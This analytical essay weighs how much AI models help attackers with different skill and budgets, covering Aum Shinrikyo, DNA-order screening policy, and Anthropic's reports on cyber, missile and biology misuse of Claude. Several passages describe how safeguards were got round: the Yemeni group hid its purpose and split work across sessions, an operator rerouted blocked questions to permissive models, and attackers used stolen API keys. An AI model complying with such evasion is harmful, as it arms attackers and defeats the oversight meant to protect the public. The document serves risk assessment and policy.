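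Aum's chemists got further. They made small amounts of several agents and larger amounts of sarin, which the cult used to kill people on more than one occasion. Danzig and colleagues judge the chemical programme to have been even more capable than the subway attack suggested. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that the attack, on 20 March 1995, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, while Transformer counts 14 dead. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) says the attack could have caused tens of thousands of casualties if the sarin had been of better quality and the method of release less crude. The cult prepared the attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. It had enough chemical skill to make a weapon, but haste and poor planning limited what it could do with it.

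The way Aum Shinrikyo was run added to its difficulties. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, restarted the biological programme in 1992, apparently on a whim. Bleek writes that the cult's procurement suffered from short attention spans and little regard for technical difficulties. The need for secrecy also set the work back. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 for buying land fraudulently, the cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know about. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that such intangible factors held Aum back just as they held back much larger state programmes. According to the publisher's summary of her later book, weapons development rarely achieves the expected results "whatever the magnitude of investment".

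### Would a model have helped Aum?

*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of writing on terrorism with unconventional weapons, notes that people on both sides of the debate cite Aum. Some think the group failed, despite its wealth and determination, because the work is very hard, while others think it came close despite elementary mistakes. Bleek takes a middle position, that Aum's struggles had as much to do with bungling as with the difficulty of the task, and he thinks a later group might bungle less.

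If Aum failed because it lacked good technical advice, a model could have helped it a great deal, since it already had the money, buildings and staff. Its biology chief also had much in common with the generalists who did surprisingly well with a model in Anthropic's crop disease exercise.

But Bleek also thinks that further obstacles would have stopped the cult even if it had solved its first problem. He mentions obtaining a dangerous strain, growing it, avoiding infection and spreading it effectively. If, for illustration, Aum had a 10 per cent chance of overcoming each of these four obstacles, independently of the others, its chance of overcoming all four would be 0.01 per cent. A model that raised one of the chances to 50 per cent would raise the total to 0.05 per cent, whereas a model that raised all four to 50 per cent would raise it to about 6 per cent. How much a model helped a group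 like Aum would therefore depend on whether it was useful at every stage.

It would also depend on whether the leaders listened. Aum had already ignored the healthy mice. Aum's scientists might have learned from a model that their product was useless, but Asahara would still have decided what to do next.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American media offices and two senators. The letters killed five people, and Transformer notes that this is still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Bleek counts Aum's programme and these letters as the only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread an airborne biological weapon.

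The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's infectious disease research institute in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010. If the FBI was right, one salaried employee succeeded where Aum Shinrikyo, with millions of dollars, had failed. His employer already had the laboratory and the organism, he had learned the work from colleagues over decades, and nobody would have found it odd to see him there.

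There are serious doubts about this conclusion. No court tested the evidence, and some of Ivins's former colleagues did not believe that he could have done the work without anyone noticing. In 2011, a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The US Government Accountability Office also criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, thinks that methods of attributing attacks have improved since 2001 but that investigators are still not fully ready to identify who is behind the next one, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

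The contrast with Aum is therefore suggestive at best. If Ivins was responsible, a model would probably have helped him little, because he already had the knowledge, equipment and material. He would also have been more dangerous than almost any novice with a model.

### Are materials still hard to obtain?

Supplies for biology have become much cheaper since the 1990s. The Hindustan Times reports that the basic toolkits for assembling and growing proteins and viruses cost a few hundred dollars online. Companies make DNA to order, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines to make their own. Transformer reports that in 2017 scientists announced they had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not harm humans, from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Aum could have afforded that many times over, and so could many individuals.

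These prices leave out most of what the buyer needs. The horsepox team were experienced virologists with a working laboratory. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes much more than its genetic material. According to the same article, no study has tested whether AI could help somebody sustain production long enough and at a large enough scale to make a weapon. A person working in secret also has to rent premises, receive deliveries, dispose of waste and explain all this to anyone who asks.

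Much of this dispute comes from confusing the cost of each item with the chance of assembling everything unnoticed. Suppose a project involves 30 dealings with outsiders, such as purchases, deliveries and visits from a landlord, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of making somebody suspicious enough to report it. The chance that nobody reports anything is 74 per cent, or 40 per cent if the risk from each dealing is 3 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how small risks of discovery can add up even when every item is cheap and legal. A larger budget might not help much, because a larger programme involves more people and more purchases.

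A report of suspicious activity is only useful if somebody acts on it. When Aum released its anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential area, neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples. The police didn't understand what they had found, and nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack almost two years later.

Difficulty getting materials probably holds back fewer people than it did in Aum's time, but it still holds back many. The price of individual items now matters less, and the skill and discretion needed to turn them into a working project matter more. A well-funded group can solve part of this problem by hiring people, but then more people know about the project.

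### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Governments and companies can also deliberately make materials harder to obtain. In biology, the control now most discussed in connection with AI is screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes synthetic DNA, explains how suppliers screen orders. The supplier first checks whether the order contains sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological hazards. If it finds one, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use, and then decides whether to make the order. The second step matters as much as the first because most customers have legitimate reasons for their orders. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may routinely order a sequence that would be alarming in an order from a stranger.

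Supplier screening happens outside the model, so it still applies to a user who persuades a chatbot to answer a dangerous question or who runs a model without safeguards at home. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes suppliers as one of the few checkpoints between knowing how to make something and being able to make it.

Screening also reduces absolute uplift. In the earlier worked example, halving the chance of having enough materials would halve the number of successes the model adds.

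Screening probably affects a person with no institution behind them more than a scientist at a well-known laboratory, who will find it easier to explain an unusual order. Other rules cover people who already work with dangerous organisms. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins to register, and the FBI vets the people who have access to these materials. A Congressional Research Service report from July 2026, as summarised by Legis1 (2026), found that no other federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity in this way.

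Chemicals have separate controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force two years after the subway attack, requires member states to declare certain activities involving listed chemicals and accept inspections. More than 40 governments also coordinate their export licences for relevant chemicals, organisms and equipment through the Australia Group, an informal body.

### The rules in late 2026

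The US government's first guidance on DNA screening, published in 2010, was voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework required scientists who received federal money for life sciences research to buy from suppliers that screened. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, and in May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff wrote to ask whether they had done so (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

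The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, report orders that raise concerns and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

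Several biosecurity experts cautiously welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA in comments to *Science*, which 王 (2026) relays in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he isn't sure NIST will get the money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She would also put more resources into vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a natural outbreak too.

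The new policy does not bind privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress could change this. Tom Cotton's Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and apply the result to every supplier in the American market. An act of Congress would also be harder for a later president to undo.

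In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. One reason they gave was that AI is eroding knowledge barriers. The argument is sensible, but the developers also have an interest in making it. As ChinaTalk notes, most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers and very little on the companies that make the models.

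Britain has relied on voluntary screening guidance, which the government published for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad even without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell to American customers.

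### What a model could change

A model could help with procurement and logistics much as it helps a small business. It can break a project into tasks, estimate a budget, compare services, fill in routine forms and track what has to happen next. An agent could also send messages and place orders. A person who has never managed a project would probably gain more than an organisation with its own purchasing staff, but only if that person had the money to carry out the plan.

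Models might also reduce the number of people who need to know about a project. Secrecy held back past programmes partly because their members couldn't freely ask outsiders for advice. Someone can ask a model a technical question without telling a colleague. But the company that runs the model may notice the conversation, so the user may only be exchanging one risk of discovery for another. A user who can afford a computer powerful enough to run a downloaded model avoids that risk, so money could increase uplift in this way too.

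There is little evidence that models already make a large difference to procurement and logistics. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of biological weapons less well than the laboratory side, which most evaluations test. Transformer suggests that today's models might have kept Aum from bungling its sarin attack, but this is speculation. The teams that planned attacks with Mythos 5 found it least helpful for acquisition and production, but they didn't have to buy anything. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study didn't help with the task about suppliers' checks, though agents have improved a lot since then.

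The Kenyan business trial may be the closest measured comparison, because participants had to spend their own money to act on the assistant's suggestions. The assistant did not detectably help them on average, but it could only give advice, and today's agents can do some of the work themselves.

Researchers could test this stage safely by giving each participant an empty room, a budget and a harmless laboratory exercise to prepare for, and letting a random half use a model. Participants would have to choose equipment, place real orders and get everything working by a deadline. Giving some a small budget and others a large one would show whether a model makes up for a lack of money or is more useful to people who already have it.

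## Hackers of different skill and budget

Breaking into a computer network takes very few of the materials that Aum struggled to obtain, and it requires no deliveries that might alarm neighbours. In the earlier worked example, the chance of having enough materials would be close to 1 for almost everyone, so nearly all the difference between users should come from know-how. A coding agent can supply much of that know-how by doing the work itself, since it can write a program, run it, read the result and try again without waiting for the user.

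Mistakes are also easier to find and fix in software than in a lab. A novice growing cells may wait days to learn that something has gone wrong, but a program usually fails at once, often with an error message that indicates the cause. An agent can therefore correct many of its own errors, which leaves less for the user to check.

Attackers still have to choose victims, stay hidden and turn what they steal into money or intelligence, so experience and budget might matter. Cybercrime is far more common than biological attacks, so investigators can study what real offenders did with a model.

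### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify what the user had done, and gave each a risk score out of 100, which was the sum of three parts.

| Part of the score | Maximum | What it covers |
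|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence from other sources, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how much the user could automate |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators |

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues summed them instead, so that a user who had built working malicious software but had no known victim would still stand out. They acknowledge that the total therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

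Between the first and second six months, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent. More users, including some with low or moderate skill, were asking for help with work inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues think AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations with less effort, but they also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic became better at spotting serious cases, the share of those cases would have grown even without a change in attackers' behaviour.

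Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and the tools they used. Guru and colleagues removed this grade from the total score and found that its correlation with the rest was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of different techniques a user tried was an equally weak predictor. The best predictor was whether a user had the model help them move between computers inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

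The highest-scoring user ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. This user tried about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users but had built software that let Claude carry out long stretches of an attack without supervision. Building such software is a form of elicitation and probably took considerable skill at the time. Anyone can now download free software that does much the same.

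Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who get the most uplift are not necessarily more skilled. Their score can't establish this, because it measures risk, not the harm the model added. Suppose a professional team would break into nine networks without a model and ten with one, while a beginner would break into none without it and two with it. The team is more dangerous and would probably score higher, but its uplift is one network and the beginner's is two. The study has no comparison group, so we don't know what any of the 832 users would have done without Claude.

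The measured correlation with skill may also be lower than the true one. A model that rates people from their prompts can easily be wrong, because an expert may delegate a whole job in one plain sentence and a beginner may paste in someone else's instructions. Random errors like these weaken a correlation. If only half the variation in each measure reflected real differences between users, a true correlation of 0.56 would be measured as 0.28.

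The choice of accounts could have a similar effect. If Anthropic tends to notice people who are either obviously skilled or obviously doing serious harm, unskilled users who do little harm will be missing, and skill and harm will look less closely related than they are. People who hid their purpose well, or who ran a model on their own computers, are missing altogether.

Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret without knowing how closely skill and risk were linked before AI. Models may have given unskilled people abilities they lacked if the link used to be strong, but may have changed little if it was always weak.

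### From a ransomware seller to a state spy

The clearest recorded case of a model replacing skill involves ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes somebody in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware and advertised it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. When announcing the case, Anthropic (2025) said the criminal had "only basic coding skills". The seller apparently couldn't write the encryption or fix faults without Claude.

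Anthropic seems to have inferred the seller's lack of skill largely from how much the seller relied on the model. Such reliance doesn't prove a lack of skill, since the same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code.

How much a model helps with ransomware depends on the user's goal. Somebody who wanted to attack a company could already buy ransomware for a few hundred dollars, as this seller's customers did, without needing the skill to write it or a model's help. The seller, who wanted to write and sell it, might have had no product without the model. Anthropic doesn't report how many buyers or victims there were, so we don't know how much harm followed.

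Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers users with more resources. Several were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal network known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A similar attack on another software supplier took data from thousands of its customers. In one breach, the attackers stole data in bulk only hours after first getting in. According to Anthropic, these operators often may not have understood the networks they were breaking into and left the details to the model.

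A Russian espionage operator used Claude more systematically. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports that link the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents rebuilt the operator's malicious software whenever security products detected it. They also registered web addresses and set up servers, so a model handled part of the procurement. There is little evidence of models doing this in biology.

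| User | What the user already had | What Claude did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller | Basic coding skills, a presence on criminal forums | Wrote the software | Packages on sale, number of victims unknown |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Stolen login details, servers, ways to profit from data | Explored networks and extracted data | Data taken from thousands of organisations |
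| Russian espionage operator | Probable state backing, experience, chosen targets | Rebuilt tools, set up servers, sorted stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted |

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Russian case can't support this, because an operator backed by an intelligence service is a sophisticated attacker. The ShinyHunters affiliates already had stolen login details and an established way of making money from them. A Chinese-speaking group used agents to look for unknown flaws in security products. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

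The best support for Anthropic's claim is the case of a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14. The activist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in common website software and built a searchable database of stolen personal records. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would once have needed a team. But it doesn't report how skilled the activist was beforehand, and anyone who could direct this campaign may well have been a competent programmer already.

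Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable rather than typical. Beginners who asked for help and got nowhere would not appear in the report, so it can't show how often unskilled people succeed. Anthropic assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but its investigators couldn't compare these attackers with similar ones who didn't use AI.

The cases are much better evidence that attacks need fewer people. Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit, and they directed every step of several of the most serious breaches. But some individuals could handle dozens of victims at once. A trial that measures only success rates could miss this gain. Suppose a skilled hacker working alone attacks 10 networks a month and breaks into 8, but with agents attacks 100 and breaks into 80. The success rate is 80 per cent in both cases, but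 there are ten times as many victims with agents.

### Trials and a contest

Few controlled trials have compared cyber novices with experts. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B, used as a chatbot, helped 31 security experts and 31 non-experts with "capture the flag" exercises, in which people break into practice systems. The model did not significantly raise completion rates compared with search engines, although novices benefited marginally. Success varied so much between participants that the study could have detected only a large effect.

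Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the larger trial by RAND, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. It focused on people below expert level. Half of the 157 participants could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimates of AI's effect weren't statistically significant, so the trial is only weak evidence that novices gain more than technical participants.

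AI helped novices most on the first questions in each attack. RAND suggests that it taught them some basics or motivated them to continue, rather than simply making them better at every step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI got at least one, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up questions. RAND's estimate that novices worked 2.2 times faster with AI covers only people who finished. If AI helped some slow people finish who would otherwise have given up, the finishers with AI and those without it were not equally able.

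By April 2026, coding agents had made most of these results out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

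On the harder challenges, technical participants had nearly always failed even with a chatbot. An agent that always succeeds would raise the success rates of both novices and technical people by almost 100 percentage points, so hacking skill would make no difference. This is stronger evidence than any from biology that a model can substitute for skill.

However, no novices took part in the new test. Nobody was defending the practice systems, and in one case an agent used progress another model had already made. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many systems with known, unpatched flaws very soon, if they can't already. Organisations that watch their networks and respond to intruders would be harder targets.

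In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), an engineer with no hacking experience solved four of five challenges with an AI system. She was also one of the researchers, and results from one technically trained person can't show how novices in general would do.

The training company Hack The Box ran a three-day contest that included 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security) reports that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of the other teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in the same contest, experienced groups had large productivity gains and less skilled ones had weaker results. Hack The Box found that elite teams with AI finished challenges three to four times faster, and warns that entry-level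 users may not know enough to check the AI's output.

These accounts can all be accurate because they use different measures. Strong teams had less room to raise their solve rate, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32. Strong teams could also have gained more percentage points than average teams, even though their solve rate rose by a smaller ratio. For example, if AI raised an average team's solve rate from 10 to 32 per cent and a strong team's from 50 to 84.5 per cent, the ratios would match those in the contest, but the strong team would gain 34.5 percentage points and the average team 22.

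The teams also weren't assigned AI agents at random, so those that entered with them may have known more about AI, and perhaps about security, than the others. If the organisers ranked the AI teams separately, the top 5 per cent of them was only six teams.

### What a larger budget buys

An attacker with more money can run the same model for longer, run many copies at once and try again after a failure. This approach suits hacking because an agent can often tell whether an attempt has worked.

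Tests usually limit how much is spent on running a model. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time human experts need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since gone well beyond the trend. Because the limit is fixed, the trend reflects better models rather than bigger budgets, so it may understate what a rich attacker could do with the same model.

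A mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI in September 2026 gives a rough idea of how much spending can matter. A model solved two problems with a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each, and reportedly solved five across attempts that cost more than $220,000 in total. The extra money seems to have helped, but each additional solution was very expensive. Hacking may not follow the same pattern, because an attacker who fails against one target can often move on to an easier one.

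The value of a larger budget therefore depends on whether the attacker needs a particular victim. Suppose 30 per cent of organisations have a weakness that a model can find, each attempt on a vulnerable organisation has a 10 per cent chance of success, and every attempt costs $20. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes one attempt per organisation.

| Budget | Chance of breaking into one chosen organisation | Expected victims if any organisation will do |
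|---|---|---|
| $20 | 3% | 0.03 |
| $200 | 20% | 0.3 |
| $2,000 | 30% | 3 |
| $20,000 | 30% | 30 |

Extra money soon stops helping a spy who wants one ministry's files, because more attempts can't find a weakness that the model is unable to recognise. But a criminal who will rob anybody gets ten times as many victims by spending ten times as much, at least until easy targets run out or defenders react. This is one reason the ShinyHunters affiliates could gain so much from agents.

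Richer attackers also have alternatives to AI. A state can employ skilled hackers, so AI agents may mainly save it wages and time, whereas somebody with $200 could never have hired a team. More money can therefore increase what a user achieves with a model while reducing how much of that achievement depends on the model.

Budget may hardly matter any more for simple attacks, since almost anyone can afford the $20 that RAND's challenges cost. Harder attacks are also getting cheaper. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that such models have reached the level of the best models from four months earlier, at a fraction of the cost. A poor attacker may therefore have to wait only a few months for abilities that once required a large budget, although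 by then a rich attacker can probably buy something better.

Some attackers steal computing time instead of paying for it. Companies that build products on a model use access keys, which work like passwords, and the model's provider bills the company for any use of its key. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic points out that stolen keys also help hide the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

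Stolen keys therefore let hackers use a model without paying for it, but getting the keys takes skill or criminal contacts. A novice who tries to buy access cheaply may be cheated. One group that Anthropic investigated sold discounted access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model and stole its customers' login details.

The most capable models are harder to obtain by either route. Claude Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary from the American think tank CSIS. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and found no malicious cyber activity on it in the cases it reported in September. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never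 got access to it.

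## A missile programme in Yemen and laboratories that already had equipment

Building a missile requires motors, metalwork and a place to launch, while a hacker can start with a laptop. The September 2026 report in which Anthropic described its hacking cases also covers people who used Claude for work on conventional weapons and for research on dangerous viruses and toxins. Most of them already had equipment, colleagues or an institution behind them. These cases are rare evidence of what well-equipped users do with a model, but almost all the information about them comes from Anthropic.

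### The group in northern Yemen

Anthropic found a group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen working on three programmes. The first was a guided rocket, and the second was a multi-stage ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. The third was a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

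The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write the software that steers and stabilises a weapon in flight, adapt a freely available autopilot and run flight simulations. Members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. Members hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions, so no single session revealed the whole project.

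The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours members were asking Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude. Outlook India's *How A Yemen-Based Houthi Weapons Cell Used Claude To Develop Missile Software* adds that some of the modelling for the ballistic missile was meant to reduce the need for physical tests, which would matter to a group with limited supplies because every launch uses up a rocket.

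### What the group had and what it lacked

Anthropic says that the users in its weapons cases had access to the hardware and already knew how to work with it, but it gives no details of the group's workshops, budget or size. The test firing implies that the group also had a finished rocket, somewhere to launch it and enough organisation to carry out the launch.

Anthropic doesn't name the group either. McPhillips writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the description appears to point to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, reports that the Houthis have fired drones and missiles at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away and now make many of their weapons inside Yemen from smuggled and imported parts. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*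 documents more than 800 missile and drone components from shipments seized at sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds that Iranian supplies were still arriving. If the group was the Houthis, a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres would not be a new ability for them, but Claude might have offered a way to design such weapons with less foreign help.

It is harder to tell what the group lacked. It may have had no software engineers, or too few, or it may have found Claude faster and cheaper. Anthropic says that the weapons users had some expertise in hardware and in firmware, the software built into a device. Claude may have saved the group time on guidance software it could have written itself, or helped it produce software it could never have written alone. The failed test doesn't show which, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the fault was in the software or the rocket.

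### Five other weapons projects

Anthropic describes five more cases, in China and Russia.

| User, as Anthropic assessed them | What the user already had | What Claude did | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tied to a Chinese defence manufacturer | An anti-torpedo project and an industry employer | Drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages, and wrote some software | Many drafts, no reported approval |
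| Freelance team in Russia | Programming work, circuit boards, ties to a university | Wrote software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation and on real boards |
| Chinese military researcher | Links to military research institutions, a locally run model | Built software for planning jamming and attacks on air defences | Twelve versions |
| Procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Customers and contracts | Found suppliers and intermediaries, drafted requests and tenders | Several orders in progress, one described as shipped |
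| Chinese defence intelligence writer | A team of three and access to many databases | Gathered public information on microwave weapons and drafted briefings | Finished reports for officials |

The procurement case is the best evidence so far that a model can help with obtaining goods, a stage that the laboratory trials left out. The manager combined Claude with agents that operate a web browser to collect prices and links for about 40 items per tender. Anthropic says this completely automated work that would otherwise have taken a clerk a lot of time. The activity was also hard to detect, because each request for a quote looked ordinary. But the manager already bought goods for a living, and one order was for several thousand spacecraft-grade solar wafers. Someone without an employer could have sent the same emails but probably couldn't have paid for the goods.

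Of these users, the Russian freelancers most resemble a small group with few resources. They started work on the swarm in mid-May 2026. Anthropic does not think they belonged to the state, and it couldn't confirm their claim to have state funding. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so they were probably working programmers before they started working on weapons. Claude seems to have let a small team that already had technical skills attempt a larger project.

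### Could a model really do this engineering?

On the day it published the cases, Anthropic also released *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which tested whether its models could do similar work. Each model wrote software to steer a simulated drone to a vehicle. The model had 12 launches in each trial and could revise the software after each one.

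Software written by Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 per cent of launches. The rate was 15 per cent for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Across all nine versions of the task, most of them harder, the rate was 20 per cent for Opus 5 and 1.6 per cent for Kimi K3. The gap between those two models was much smaller on an easier task, dropping a weight near a stationary target, where Kimi K3 succeeded on 83 per cent of flights and Opus 5 on nearly all.

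Claude's uplift depends partly on how much better it is than other models, because a user who can't get Claude may turn to one of them. The Chinese military researcher was already running another model alongside Claude. For a user like that, Claude adds only the difference between its help and the next best model's, which could be large for a difficult guidance problem and close to zero for a simple one.

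The models worked alone in these tests, without the internet or real hardware, so an engineer could presumably get more out of them. Anthropic says it did not measure uplift directly. A simulated crash also destroys no hardware. A group with a stock of rockets can learn from a few real failures, as the one in Yemen tried to, but someone with no rocket can't produce the data the model would need to find the fault. Anthropic expects models to give scarce expertise to groups with few resources and extra labour to states short of engineers, but it thinks a lack of materials will still hold many of them back.

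### Scientists with laboratories

Anthropic describes the users in the five biological cases in its misuse report as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

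The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but this did not stop the research. The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude later helped edit documents reporting the research.

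In the second case, a researcher used thousands of messages over several weeks to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher seemed to belong to a credible institution, and labels in the data suggested that the group had samples of the virus. Safeguards on the stronger models confined the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited, mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. The researcher's training and laboratory did not lead to a large uplift, because the available models could add little to what someone in the field already knew.

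The third user had Opus 5 draft a grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A specialist could presumably have written the application without Claude, so the clearest benefit was the time saved.

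The last two users worked on venoms and toxins in state-supported research programmes, largely for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports. The classifiers hardly interfered in either case, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons. Anthropic banned both users for getting around its regional restrictions.

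Some press coverage made the cases sound more definite. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, writes that Anthropic disrupted "several potential plots". But nobody has established that there was a plot, and in three of the five cases Claude did most of what the user asked before Anthropic closed the account. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips describes the efforts as potentially concerning, whereas Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science.

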